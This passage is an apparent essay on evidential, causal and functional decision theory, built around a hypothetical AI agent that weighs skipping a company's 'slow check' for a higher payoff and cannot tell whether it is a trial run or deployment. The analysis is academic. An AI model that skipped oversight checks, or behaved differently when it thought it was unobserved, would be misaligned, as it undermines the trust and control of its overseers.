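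Neal describes the same pattern in people. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. Participants who know their own probability can work out the forecast before they choose, so their choice adds no evidence. For participants who don't know their group, ρ is 0.6. Neal thinks people could hardly fail to know their group if it depended on age or height, but could easily not know it if it depended on brain volume or gene variants. A model's weights are more like gene variants, because an agent can have them without knowing what they will make it do.

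### Correlation without causation in Stern's example

Stern's worry about uncertain causal hypotheses, mentioned earlier, has the same mathematics. In the version Schwarz works through, an agent considers an intervention I and an outcome O that the intervention doesn't affect. The agent is 50% confident in each of two hypotheses. Under one, I and O each have a 0.9 chance of occurring. Under the other, each has a 0.1 chance. I and O are independent under both.

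Before considering the intervention, the agent gives O a probability of 0.5. If I occurs, the agent's confidence in the 0.9 hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its probability for O becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If I doesn't occur, its probability for O becomes 0.18. The difference between 0.82 and 0.18 is 0.64, which equals ρ when *q* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 (0.16 divided by 0.25).

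Stern's repair, like the rule of Lewis and Skyrms, weights each hypothesis by the agent's current confidence in it, so the spurious correlation doesn't affect the calculation. If each possible value of *q* counts as a hypothesis, checking has a value of 10*m* and skipping has a value of 10*m* + 1, so the agent skips however unsure it is of *q*.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, state the general principle for AI agents that are part of the environment they act in. In their model, a hidden state *s* influences both the agent's action and what the agent observes afterwards. If the agent is certain of the hidden state, its act can't change the weight that EDT gives to that state, so EDT and CDT agree. (This holds when EDT conditions on the next action alone. A version for sequences of choices, which conditions on everything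 the agent plans to do, can still disagree with CDT.)

Everitt and colleagues also find that CDT's advice depends on where the modeller puts the uncertainty. The modeller can rewrite any of these problems with a single hidden state that is certain and treat everything else as chance after the act. This changes neither the probability of anything the agent observes nor EDT's advice, but it changes CDT's advice to match EDT's. In the slow check, the rewritten model would treat the permissions as a chance result of the agent's act, which is wrong because the company set them beforehand. But Everitt and colleagues knew of no general rule for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

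### What weakens the tie

The formula for ρ assumes a trial run with the same weights and the same input as the agent. For other forecasters, let *r* be the probability that the forecast is "check". The correlation is then:

ρ = b × Var(q) / (m(1 − m))

Here *b* is the average rise in *r* for each unit rise in *q*, which is the covariance of *q* and *r* divided by Var(*q*). It equals 1 for an exact trial run. The examples below all use the agent that thinks its *q* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05.

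Errors in the forecast reduce *b*. If the company records the wrong result 10% of the time, *b* is 0.8 and ρ falls from 0.81 to 0.65. EDT recommends the check as long as the error rate is below about 44%.

Changing the input can weaken the tie more. Suppose the real task mentions a deadline that the trial left out, and the policy that skips 95% of the time under a deadline skips only half the time without one. The forecast is then "check" with probability 0.95 or 0.5, depending on the policy, so *b* is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.41. If both policies check 95% of the time when there is no deadline, *b* and ρ are both 0, even though the agent and its forecaster have the same weights.

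Fine-tuning a copy has a similar effect when it makes different policies behave more alike. If the tuned copy of the usual checker outputs "check" 80% of the time, and the tuned copy of the usual skipper outputs it 20% of the time, ρ is 0.54. Tuning that raised or lowered *r* by the same amount for both policies would not change ρ, so a biased forecaster can be as closely tied to the agent's choice as an unbiased one.

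It is less clear how quickly the tie weakens between different models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute about self-prediction. One group of researchers found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Another group argued that models simply predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. If the second group is right, *b* should decline gradually as the predictor becomes less like the agent, with no special drop when it stops being a copy.

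The company can also strengthen the tie by making many trial runs and forecasting whichever act was more common. Then *r* will be close to 1 or 0, and ρ rises to about 0.9. Reusing the random seed under identical numerical conditions would make the agent repeat the trial run token for token. In that case ρ is 1 even for an agent that knows its *q* is 0.7, because the sampling draws are now part of the common cause.

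### Could self-knowledge remove the correlation?

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational agent would know enough about itself for EDT to agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains their argument with a tickle. Suppose your little finger tingles whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you know whether your finger is tingling, you learn nothing more about the money from your choice.

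Real choosers have no such tingle, but Eells thought that knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, played the same role. He argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through what the agent believes and wants. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has any information that its choice could give it about the common cause. In the slow check, this means that self-knowledge fixes *q*, so the variance and ρ are both zero and EDT recommends skipping.

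Jeffrey placed the relevant self-knowledge at the end of deliberation, and Brian Skyrms asked whether deliberation would ever reach that point. In Skyrms's model, the agent assigns a probability to each act and shifts probability towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. The difference between the two conditional probabilities, ρ, shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain what it will do.

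For the slow check, suppose that ρ is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided and shrinks in proportion to *m*(1 − *m*) as it makes up its mind. The agent first leans towards checking, since ρ is far above 0.1. At about 97% confidence, ρ falls to 0.1 and the two acts look equally good, so deliberation stops. The agent is then almost sure that it will check, and EDT and CDT still disagree.

Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two acts look equally good. In his model, ρ keeps shrinking as long as the agent learns about its own inclinations. The agent may move towards taking one box at first, but from a wide range of starting points it eventually becomes certain that it will take both.

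Huttegger's result requires that the agent's choice depend only on its beliefs, its desires and its decision rule, and that the agent can learn all of these by reflection. He accepts that the reconciliation may fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. David Lewis had made a related objection, that decision theory should also cover agents who can't tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of two theories, and that who can follow them is a separate question. That is a fair reply in a dispute between theories, but it doesn't help an EDT agent that lacks this self-knowledge.

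A language model may well lack it, particularly if it reasons at length before acting. Its *q* is an average over the chains of reasoning it might write, and none of them exist when it starts writing. Blandfort and Pawar found a weak correlation (0.24) between models' forecasts of their own behaviour and what they did, even when the models were given the exact test items.

There is also evidence that models can partly predict where their reasoning will lead. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and estimated each model's choice probabilities from ten runs with written reasoning. Each model was also asked, without reasoning, to predict its eventual choice and, for comparison, to answer the dilemma directly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the direct answers were. Across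 all tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Still, no model scored much above 70% on the dilemmas, so considerable uncertainty about *q* probably remained.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models with post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) largely settle the topic of an open-ended reply before they write its first token. If a model also settles whether to check before it starts writing, its *q* will be close to 0 or 1. That would help the tickle defence only if the model could identify the decision before acting. Otherwise it would weaken the defence, because a *q* close to 0 or 1 that the model can't identify gives a high ρ.

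Telling the model its *q* is difficult because the information changes the input. If a developer adds the sentence "you carry out this check 70% of the time" to the task, that figure describes the model's policy for the prompt without the sentence. A model that believed the sentence and followed EDT would skip the check, which would make the sentence false.

A further difficulty concerns how much of the deliberation the forecaster has seen. Neal discusses an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992, in which they told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their next choice from their earlier answers. Supposedly, 92% of those who chose one box had found the large prize in it, against 17% of those who chose both, which would make ρ 0.75. There was no such program, but 65% of the participants took one box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that participants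 may have thought the program detected only their *initial* inclinations. In that case, anyone who had noticed their own inclination would have no evidential reason to take one box. (Neal sees little sign that they did think this.)

A trial run includes the agent's whole deliberation, not just its initial inclination. Suppose the agent reasons towards checking, notices this, infers that the company has probably granted wide permissions, and switches to skipping. If the trial run followed the same reasoning, it switched too, and the forecast was "skip". Reflecting once more can't make the agent's choice differ from the forecast unless different sampling draws lead its reasoning away from the trial run's.

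### Deterministic software twins

The limiting case involves no sampling. Two copies of a deterministic program run on separate machines with identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000, at no cost to itself, or take $1,000, and each cares only about its own money. The copies always make the same choice, so either both receive $1,000,000 or both receive $1,000.

CDT recommends that each copy take the $1,000, because a copy's choice has no effect on the other machine. If a copy is 20% confident that its twin will send the money, the expected value under CDT is $200,000 for sending and $201,000 for taking. But every copy that sends gets $1,000,000, and every copy that takes gets $1,000. EDT recommends sending because it uses these figures.

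Everitt and colleagues call the tie between two players with the same source code *logical* rather than causal, and say that the causal graphs used for CDT and EDT omit it. For an agent that doesn't yet know what its program will output, the tie makes ρ equal to 1. Someone who has already read the output knows that only one of the two results is possible, so for them *m* is 0 or 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and ρ is undefined. The correlation therefore exists only for the agent that needs advice, one that hasn't finished working out what it will do.

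A twin can't make its choice differ from its copy's by thinking of something clever, because the copy thinks of it too. It would need a random number from outside the program or a difference in its input. The designer of the experiment might barely notice such a difference, for example a message saying that the other copy has already chosen. In the slow check, the agent's instructions might mention that the company has already set its permissions, when the trial run's instructions did not. If that sentence leads the agent to reason that the forecast no longer matters, ρ could fall a long way.

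### A bet against causal decision theorists

Causal decision theorists usually answer the complaint that they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor gave them worse options. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, designed a bet to avoid this reply by letting the agent decline without losing anything. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. She is right 75% of the time.

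Whichever box the buyer chooses contains $3 with probability 0.25. The buyer therefore gets $0.75 on average for $1, an expected loss of $0.25. EDT recommends buying neither.

CDT uses the probabilities that the buyer assigns to the predictions before taking the choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Under CDT, that box therefore has an expected value of at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected gain of at least $0.50, so CDT recommends buying.

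A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer then treats its Tuesday choice like any other future event. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

The seller needs only a small advantage over chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can still profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and about $2.22. A buyer that chose between the boxes by an unpredictable coin toss would be safe from the original bet, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic program can't do this if the seller has its source code. Sampling isn't enough to make a language model unpredictable either. If the seller knows that a model buys one of the boxes 75% of the time and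 the other 25%, she can always predict the more common choice and be right 75% of the time, which is enough to profit from the original bet.

Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the bet works only against agents that keep the beliefs they had before deliberating. He thinks a causal reasoner should choose an act that is best according to its beliefs *at the time of choice*. As the buyer leans towards the first box, it should become more confident that the first box is empty, which makes the second look better. As it leans towards the second, the reverse happens. If it leans towards buying neither, it should expect to find money in both. No choice is stable, so the buyer remains undecided.

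Schwarz argues that if the predictor can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. A model that ends up sampling the two boxes with equal probability fits this case. A trial run would match its purchase only half the time, so the model would gain $0.50 on average. A model at temperature zero doesn't fit, because the trial run would resolve its indecision in the same way. Schwarz says that a buyer whose indecision is predictable has no stable option. He thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box in that case, though he could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything there.

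Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different modification. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, some in which the first box is probably empty and others in which the second is, and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. The buyer would then buy neither box but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz's reply requires the causal reasoner to give up the independence assumption. A buyer that treated its choice as independent of the prediction would have no reason to take its leaning towards the first box as evidence that the box was empty, so it would buy that box. In the slow check, revising beliefs during deliberation changes what a CDT agent expects but not what it does. Suppose an agent thinks its *q* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. It first values skipping at 6 and checking at 5. Once it is sure that it will skip, its probability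 that the forecast was "check" drops from 0.5 to 0.095, and the value of skipping falls to 1.95 and that of checking to 0.95. It now expects the ordinary permissions, but it still skips because skipping has the higher value.

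## Should the causal graph place the decision at the policy instead of the action?

So far, the agent has chosen an act, but CDT's formula doesn't require this. An agent could instead ask which *policy* would have the best effects, and a policy can influence a forecast made too early for the act to affect. In the graph, this means adding a policy node, a variable for whatever produces the agent's choice, and treating it as the node the agent sets.

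### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn approaches the idea through the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers to pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on the scan, so at noon you will have no reason to drink, whatever the scan showed. If you can foresee that, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

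In a graph of acts and outside events, nothing connects the drinking to the scan, so drinking looks pointless. Spohn thinks such a graph leaves out the most important variable. He adds a *decision node*, S, for the agent's whole state of mind in deciding, made up of its beliefs, its desires and the intention they lead to. If you make up your mind before midnight, S causes both the scan result and the drinking. You should then decide to drink, because the money outweighs the sickness, and at noon you carry out the decision without reconsidering it.

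Spohn calls graphs with decision nodes *reflexive*, since the agent represents its own deciding in them. Applied to the slow check, his construction goes like this:

1. Start with the usual graph, A → U ← F, in which nothing links the act to the forecast.
2. Add the decision state S as the direct cause of the act.
3. Look for something to explain the forecaster's success. The act and the forecast don't cause each other, so they must have a common cause.
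4. Let S be that common cause: A ← S → F.

Ellery Eells had already taken the first three steps, but he ended with a different graph:

F ← X → S → A

Here some obscure earlier factor X influences both the forecast and the decision state. Eells used his metatickle argument to defend taking both boxes. Spohn's graph has no X, and the decision itself causes the forecast. If each decision leads to the matching forecast 90% of the time, Spohn gets the same values as EDT, 9 for checking and 2 for skipping, but derives them from ordinary causal arrows.

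Spohn also wants a smaller graph, without S, that an agent could use to pick an act. When he deletes a common cause, he draws an arrow between its two effects to preserve their correlation. If the arrow followed the order of time, it would run from the forecast to the act, and an agent that treated its act as an intervention would cut it. He therefore draws it from act to forecast, arguing that a decision can have side effects before or after the act and that the timing makes no difference to the causal structure. He calls this a "shadow arrow". It stands in for the hidden common cause and doesn't mean that the act changes the past.

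Spohn denies that this turns CDT into EDT. In the case of the smoking gene, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so. But he argues that if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a person who knew this should not have the desire and so should not smoke. For Spohn, a correlation matters only when the agent's own decision state is the common cause.

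To choose a value for S, an agent needs other values to compare it with. But Spohn holds that a deciding agent is certain of its own decision state, and he says little about what the other states would be. In an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett arrives at a similar theory and fills this gap more simply. Barnett's policy node takes values such as "be the kind of agent that carries out the check in this problem", and the agent picks the value with the best causal effects.

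Both accounts need a boundary between the policy and the things that merely influence it. If the smoking gene counted as part of a smoker's policy, the smoker would be choosing whether to have the gene. Barnett wants to exclude the gene, but admits that where to draw the line in general looks "worryingly arbitrary". The line is no easier to draw in a language model, because the same weights hold both the model's way of deciding and everything else it has learned.

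### Deciding after the forecast

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but an agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has filled them. Its decision then seems to come too late to cause the prediction.

Spohn replies that an agent can *deliberate* late without *deciding* late. Perhaps it was committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and deliberation uncovers that commitment. Similarly, most people believe that no polar bears live wild in Africa, though they have never considered it. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

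Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they used to hold and come to a quite different conclusion. Spohn doesn't deny this, but he uses "decided" in a strong sense, in which an agent that leaves room for a second decision has not yet decided. They then disagree about whether agents in Newcomb's problem have ever decided in this sense before the prediction. For people, this seems doubtful. For a language model at temperature zero, something close to it is true, because the weights already determine what the model will do on any given input, though whether the model has *decided* anything at that stage is a separate question.

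### Weights file, decision rule or algorithm

"The policy" could refer to several things in a piece of software, and the choice among them determines which copies an agent counts as under its influence.

Salamon's *Decision theory* describes two alternatives to placing the choice at the action node. One is to place it at the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between its inputs and outputs. An agent that does this takes one box if the predictor scanned its brain, because different circuitry would have led to a different scan. It cooperates with another machine only if its own cooperative circuitry physically causes the other machine to cooperate.

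The agent could instead place its choice at the output of the abstract algorithm that the circuitry runs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in timeless decision theory. An algorithm has the same output wherever it runs, so the agent cooperates with any machine that is likely enough to be running the same one, even if neither has examined the other. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, is based on the same idea. An FDT agent chooses how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave.

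MacDermott and colleagues express these options in what they call mechanised causal graphs. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule, R. The forecaster's method, M, depends on that rule:

A ← R → M → F

EDT conditions on A in this graph, CDT intervenes on A, and FDT intervenes on R.

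The graph does not specify what it means to intervene on R. If two agents have identical source code, changing one agent's rule could mean altering the compiled program on its own machine, without affecting the other agent. MacDermott and colleagues call this the physical reading. On their logical reading, changing the rule means altering how the source code compiles everywhere, so the other agent changes too. An agent that chooses its rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem on either reading. Against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, it defects on the physical reading and cooperates on the logical one.

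Barnett gets some twins to cooperate using only physical causes, by moving the policy node further back. This node is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, that is its original source code, even if handwritten. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a machine that runs it. The writing is the policy node, and both machines are its effects. But if the professor only tells the students to design an agent with their favourite decision theory, and they happen to build identical agents, each agent has its own policy node and neither can influence the other. FDT does not distinguish between these two cases.

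For a language model, Barnett's rule would place the decision node at the file of trained weights. The copy loaded in the agent's server memory would be too late, since changing it could not affect a trial run that finished last week on another server. The next table compares Barnett's placement with FDT's for several possible forecasters.

| Forecaster | Is the forecast an effect of the agent's weights file? | Does the forecast depend on what the agent's algorithm outputs on this task? |
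|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Yes | Yes |
| Self-forecast | Yes | Only if the model answers by working through the task |
| Copy tuned from the agent's weights | Yes | Only if it can still reproduce that computation |
| Outside model trained on the agent's outputs | Yes | Unclear, as it learned from outputs on other tasks |
| Model tuned separately from the same base model | No | Only if the two models compute the same thing |
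| Identical program written independently | No | Yes |

An agent that places the decision at its policy still has to assume independence. In a comment under her essay, Salamon explains that an agent that sets its innards must treat them as uncorrelated with everything they don't physically affect, including another agent's innards. Two models tuned separately from the same base model may behave very similarly. If one of them treats its decision as a choice of its own final weights, it ignores this similarity, just as an ordinary CDT agent ignores the link between its action and the prediction.

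### Evidence that arrives after the policy

A policy is set before the agent learns anything about its situation, so the best policy can require an action that no longer looks best once the agent has learned more. Suppose the company tells the agent, before it acts, that it has the wide permissions. CDT and EDT then both recommend skipping the check, for a payoff of 11 instead of 10. But an agent choosing a policy in advance would choose to check on hearing this news, because a reliable forecaster mostly grants wide permissions to agents that would check.

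MacDermott and colleagues call an agent *updateless* if it chooses its rule without conditioning on what it has observed. They consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99% of the time. CDT and EDT agents can expect $11,000, while an agent that had bound itself to take one box whenever it saw the million could expect $990,010.

Such problems need careful wording because an agent could adopt a rule to check only when it has ordinary permissions. A forecast of "check" would make it skip, and a forecast of "skip" would make it check, so no forecaster could be reliable. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the forecaster predict the agent's *rule*, for instance what it would do if told that its permissions are wide.

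Barnett's theory is also updateless. In one example, a psychologist tosses a fair coin. On heads he pays you $1,000,000, provided he predicted that you would hand over $5 on tails. The coin lands tails and he asks for the $5. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50, so Barnett accepts the awkward conclusion that you should pay, although you now know that you will get nothing for it. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in this case. The defence is that agents who follow the theory can make promises that others have reason to believe, as when a stranded driver promises a reward to a stranger who can tell whether the driver means it.

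### Which theory would a policy-maker choose?

In Sjölander's model, a policy-maker can choose how agents decide by setting the decision theory of a whole population. The model represents each variable as a function of its causes plus a random term. An arrow runs directly from the decision theory, D, to the forecast, because how an agent decides may show in its eye movements, body language or neural activity.

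Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Write A = 1 if the agent takes both boxes and Y = 1 if the predictor expects it to. The payoff is then:

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

If the policy-maker sets everyone's theory to CDT, everyone takes both boxes, and the average payoff is x + z(1 − P(Y = 1 | do(D = CDT))). If the policy-maker chooses EDT and the predictor is accurate enough, everyone takes one box, for an average of z(1 − P(Y = 1 | do(D = EDT))). Now define:

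Δ = P(Y = 1 | do(D = CDT)) − P(Y = 1 | do(D = EDT))

The average under CDT exceeds the average under EDT by x − zΔ, so CDT does better when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.1 in the slow check.

Sjölander also proves that a population that follows CDT does at least as well as one that follows EDT if agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because an agent's decision theory may also affect the payoff through the predictor's forecast.

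An EDT agent compares the same ratio with ρ, which can be very different from Δ. Suppose two manufacturers each supply 100 agents. Ninety of the first manufacturer's agents and ten of the second's carry out the slow check, and the forecaster bases its forecasts only on the manufacturer's name. Then ρ is 0.8. Now suppose the policy-maker makes all 200 agents follow EDT, and they all check because of that correlation. The forecaster still grants wide permissions only to the first manufacturer's agents, so the average payoff is 5. If the policy-maker had made them all follow CDT, they would all have skipped the check, and the average would have been 6. Changing the agents' decision theory doesn't affect the forecasts, so Δ is 0.

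If the company instead gives every agent an exact trial run at temperature zero, a change of theory changes every forecast, so Δ is 1 and the averages are 10 under EDT and 1 under CDT. With a tuned copy, Δ can be as high as 1 or as low as 0. If a developer retrains an agent to decide differently but the company keeps using a copy it tuned on the agent's old behaviour, the copy's forecasts stay the same until someone tunes it again, however accurate it used to be.

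Records of past choices and forecasts are therefore not enough to estimate Δ. Before the forecasts are made, someone has to change how agents decide, then see whether the forecasts change. MacDermott and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which a researcher randomly assigns decision rules to agents. That is hard to do with people, but a developer could fine-tune several versions of a model to decide differently and submit them all to the same forecaster.

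The policy-maker might also do better with a theory that randomises. If the company forecasts from a single trial run, a policy of checking with probability *q* is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*, so always checking is best. This holds even for an agent that knows its *q* is 0.7, for which ρ is 0 and EDT recommends skipping. But if the company makes 101 trial runs and forecasts the more common act, a policy of skipping a third of the time will almost always get the forecast "check", and it averages about 10.3. Sjölander's general condition for such a mixed policy to be best is that the probability of an unfavourable forecast is rising at a rate of exactly x/z as the agent takes the dominant act more often.

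### Choosing a policy when the weights are already fixed

Sjölander's policy-maker acts before the forecast, whereas a deployed model acts after it. The developer finishes training, the company makes its forecast, and only then does the model begin to reason about the task. If W is the weights and S is the reasoning in the deployed run, the graph is:

F ← W → S → A

This is Eells's graph, with the weights as his obscure factor X. Spohn's graph needs one variable that both causes the forecast and is under the agent's control. The weights cause the forecast, but nothing the model does during the run alters them. The agent more plausibly controls its reasoning, but the reasoning happens after the forecast and so can't cause it.

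Barnett discusses a version of this objection. Soares and Benja Fallenstein described a case in which a possible blackmailer already has an agent's original source code. They argued that an agent reasoning causally, even about its policy, would think it had no influence over that earlier copy. Barnett finds this incoherent. If the agent's eventual choice will match what is in the original code, then by choosing a policy it chooses what the original code was like. On this view, the agent controls what kind of agent it is, though not the programmer who wrote the code.

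But a model's choice can match its code without controlling it. When a model at temperature zero decides, after reasoning, to carry out the check, it learns that its weights were the kind that lead to checking, but it did not make them that way. An EDT agent can use this evidence without having any influence over the weights. A causal decision theorist needs the choice to affect the weights, and in a deployed model the causal influence runs from the weights to the choice.

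Some of a model's actions at run time affect later forecasts. Suppose an agent has a memory file that all its later runs will read, including any trial runs. If it writes "always carry out the slow check" in the file before the company makes its trial run, the note influences both the forecast and the later act. The agent has then chosen part of its policy in the ordinary causal sense, much like someone who decides about the toxin before midnight. A note written after the trial run would not affect that forecast.

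Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that an agent who knows about the boxes in advance should bind itself to taking one box, if it can. But he says that such an agent no longer decides anything when the boxes arrive, since it is only carrying out the plan. He reads Spohn as recommending that everyone bind themselves this way before they know whether they will ever meet the problem. On Schwarz's view, a developer could have good reason to train a model that always checks, but the developer's reason would not give a model still deliberating after the forecast any reason to check.

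### Supposing that an algorithm had a different output

FDT avoids the problem of timing because an algorithm's output is a mathematical fact and doesn't happen at any particular time. The same reasoning leads both the trial run and the deployed run to check, and FDT treats both checks as consequences of one output. However, the agent has to reason about impossibilities, namely what would follow if the algorithm gave a different output from the one it does give.

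In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) considers a deterministic decision function *f* that returns *b* when given problem *x*. To compare its options, the agent must ask what would follow if *f(x)* were *c*, although that is logically impossible. Topper, who favours functional decision theory, thinks any theory for deterministic agents has to handle such questions somehow, and would choose between theories by how much utility they achieve.

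Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never say how to work out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. By the ordinary standards of proof, everything follows from one. So if a model's algorithm in fact outputs "check", supposing that it outputs "skip" would imply both that the permissions are ordinary and that they are wide. He also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output on this task may assume that its outputs on all other tasks stay the same. For an outside forecaster that learned from those other outputs, the answer determines whether the supposition changes the forecast.

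Schwarz wonders why the agent can't make the less exotic supposition that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act. This supposition is possible, since such agents could exist, and it is what the values of Barnett's policy node describe. MacDermott and colleagues also see a gap in FDT, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment. They suggest that an updateless form of EDT, which conditions on the decision rule, is probably an adequate substitute.

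Schwarz also finds FDT's advice "insane" in some cases. Suppose a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

In another of his cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, and you end up with a worse life than a CDT agent would.

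A defender of FDT replied in the comments under Schwarz's post that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent never receives the threat, so the case in which it does badly can't arise. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, the defender argued, the FDT agent receives the threat less often than a CDT agent and does better overall. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, though he could see no such advantage in the case about having children. But he thinks it is fairer to compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came to face them. In the slow check, skipping does better on Schwarz's test, while checking does better on the population average.

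Even the population average depends on which problems are common. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Similarly, a company that cared mainly about speed could give wide permissions to AI agents that would skip the check. Another commenter, under Schwarz's post on binding, replied that people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas such demons are rare.

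Schwarz suspected that the case for FDT gets much of its force from simple assumptions about what agents want. Twin prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own will both stay silent under CDT. To make an agent that succeeds in the real world, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. A developer could similarly train the agent to value carrying out the slow check. If the agent valued this at more than 1, CDT would recommend the check whatever the forecast had been.

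## What changes if the prediction is made by running the agent?

The reasoning in a trial run causes the forecast of what the deployed model will do, while the deployed model's own reasoning comes too late to affect it. If both runs get identical inputs, the model can't tell which run it is. It may be the trial run, in which case its choice causally determines the permissions, so even under CDT it has a reason to carry out the slow check.

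### Not knowing which run one is

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), used this idea to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. People can let the choice depend on anything about themselves, even on whether the words in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters. Aaronson concluded that a predictor who is never wrong must be able to predict everything about a person, and so amounts to a second copy of them. Somebody facing the boxes therefore can't know whether they are the original or the copy. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Radford Neal, 2006) makes much the same argument. Neal had first written it up about twenty years earlier, in a paper that *Mind* rejected.

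Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the predictor's run. If it is, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and the real agent gets that money whatever it then chooses. If it isn't, taking one box gives up $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by:

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

With *s* at 1/2, the expected gain from one-boxing is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever *s* is above 1/1,001. In the slow check, an agent with a 1/2 probability of being the trial run gains an expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 by checking, and checking is better whenever *s* is above 1/11. Both calculations assume that the agent in the predictor's run cares about what the agent in the real run gets.

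When the prediction is made by running the agent, CDT's advice changes because the agent's choice might now cause the forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that an agent that reasons about simulations influences either the forecast or the act, but never both. It can even treat the other run's choice as independent of its own. This differs from choosing a policy node or the output of an algorithm, where one choice influences both the forecast and the act.

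### When only some forecasts come from a run

The probability of 1/2 seems natural when there is always exactly one trial run. Cooper and colleagues also consider a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box.

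An agent facing the boxes could then be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulated agent after tails. Philosophers disagree about how to divide the probability. *Halfing* leaves heads at 1/2, because the agent would face the boxes either way, and so gives the simulation 1/4. *Thirding* counts how many runs to expect in each position and gives each of the three 1/3. (The same dispute arises over Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first waking, and has to say how likely heads is.)

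In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends one box under both thirding and halfing. The choice of rule can matter in the slow check, where the stakes are smaller. Suppose the company makes a trial run for 15% of tasks and sets the permissions by coin toss for the others. Agents that always check average 5.75, and agents that always skip average 5.25. Under thirding, the probability of being a trial run is 0.15/1.15, or about 13%, which is above 1/11, so CDT recommends the check. Under halfing, the probability is 7.5%, which is below 1/11, so CDT recommends skipping.

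### Making CDT agree with the best policy

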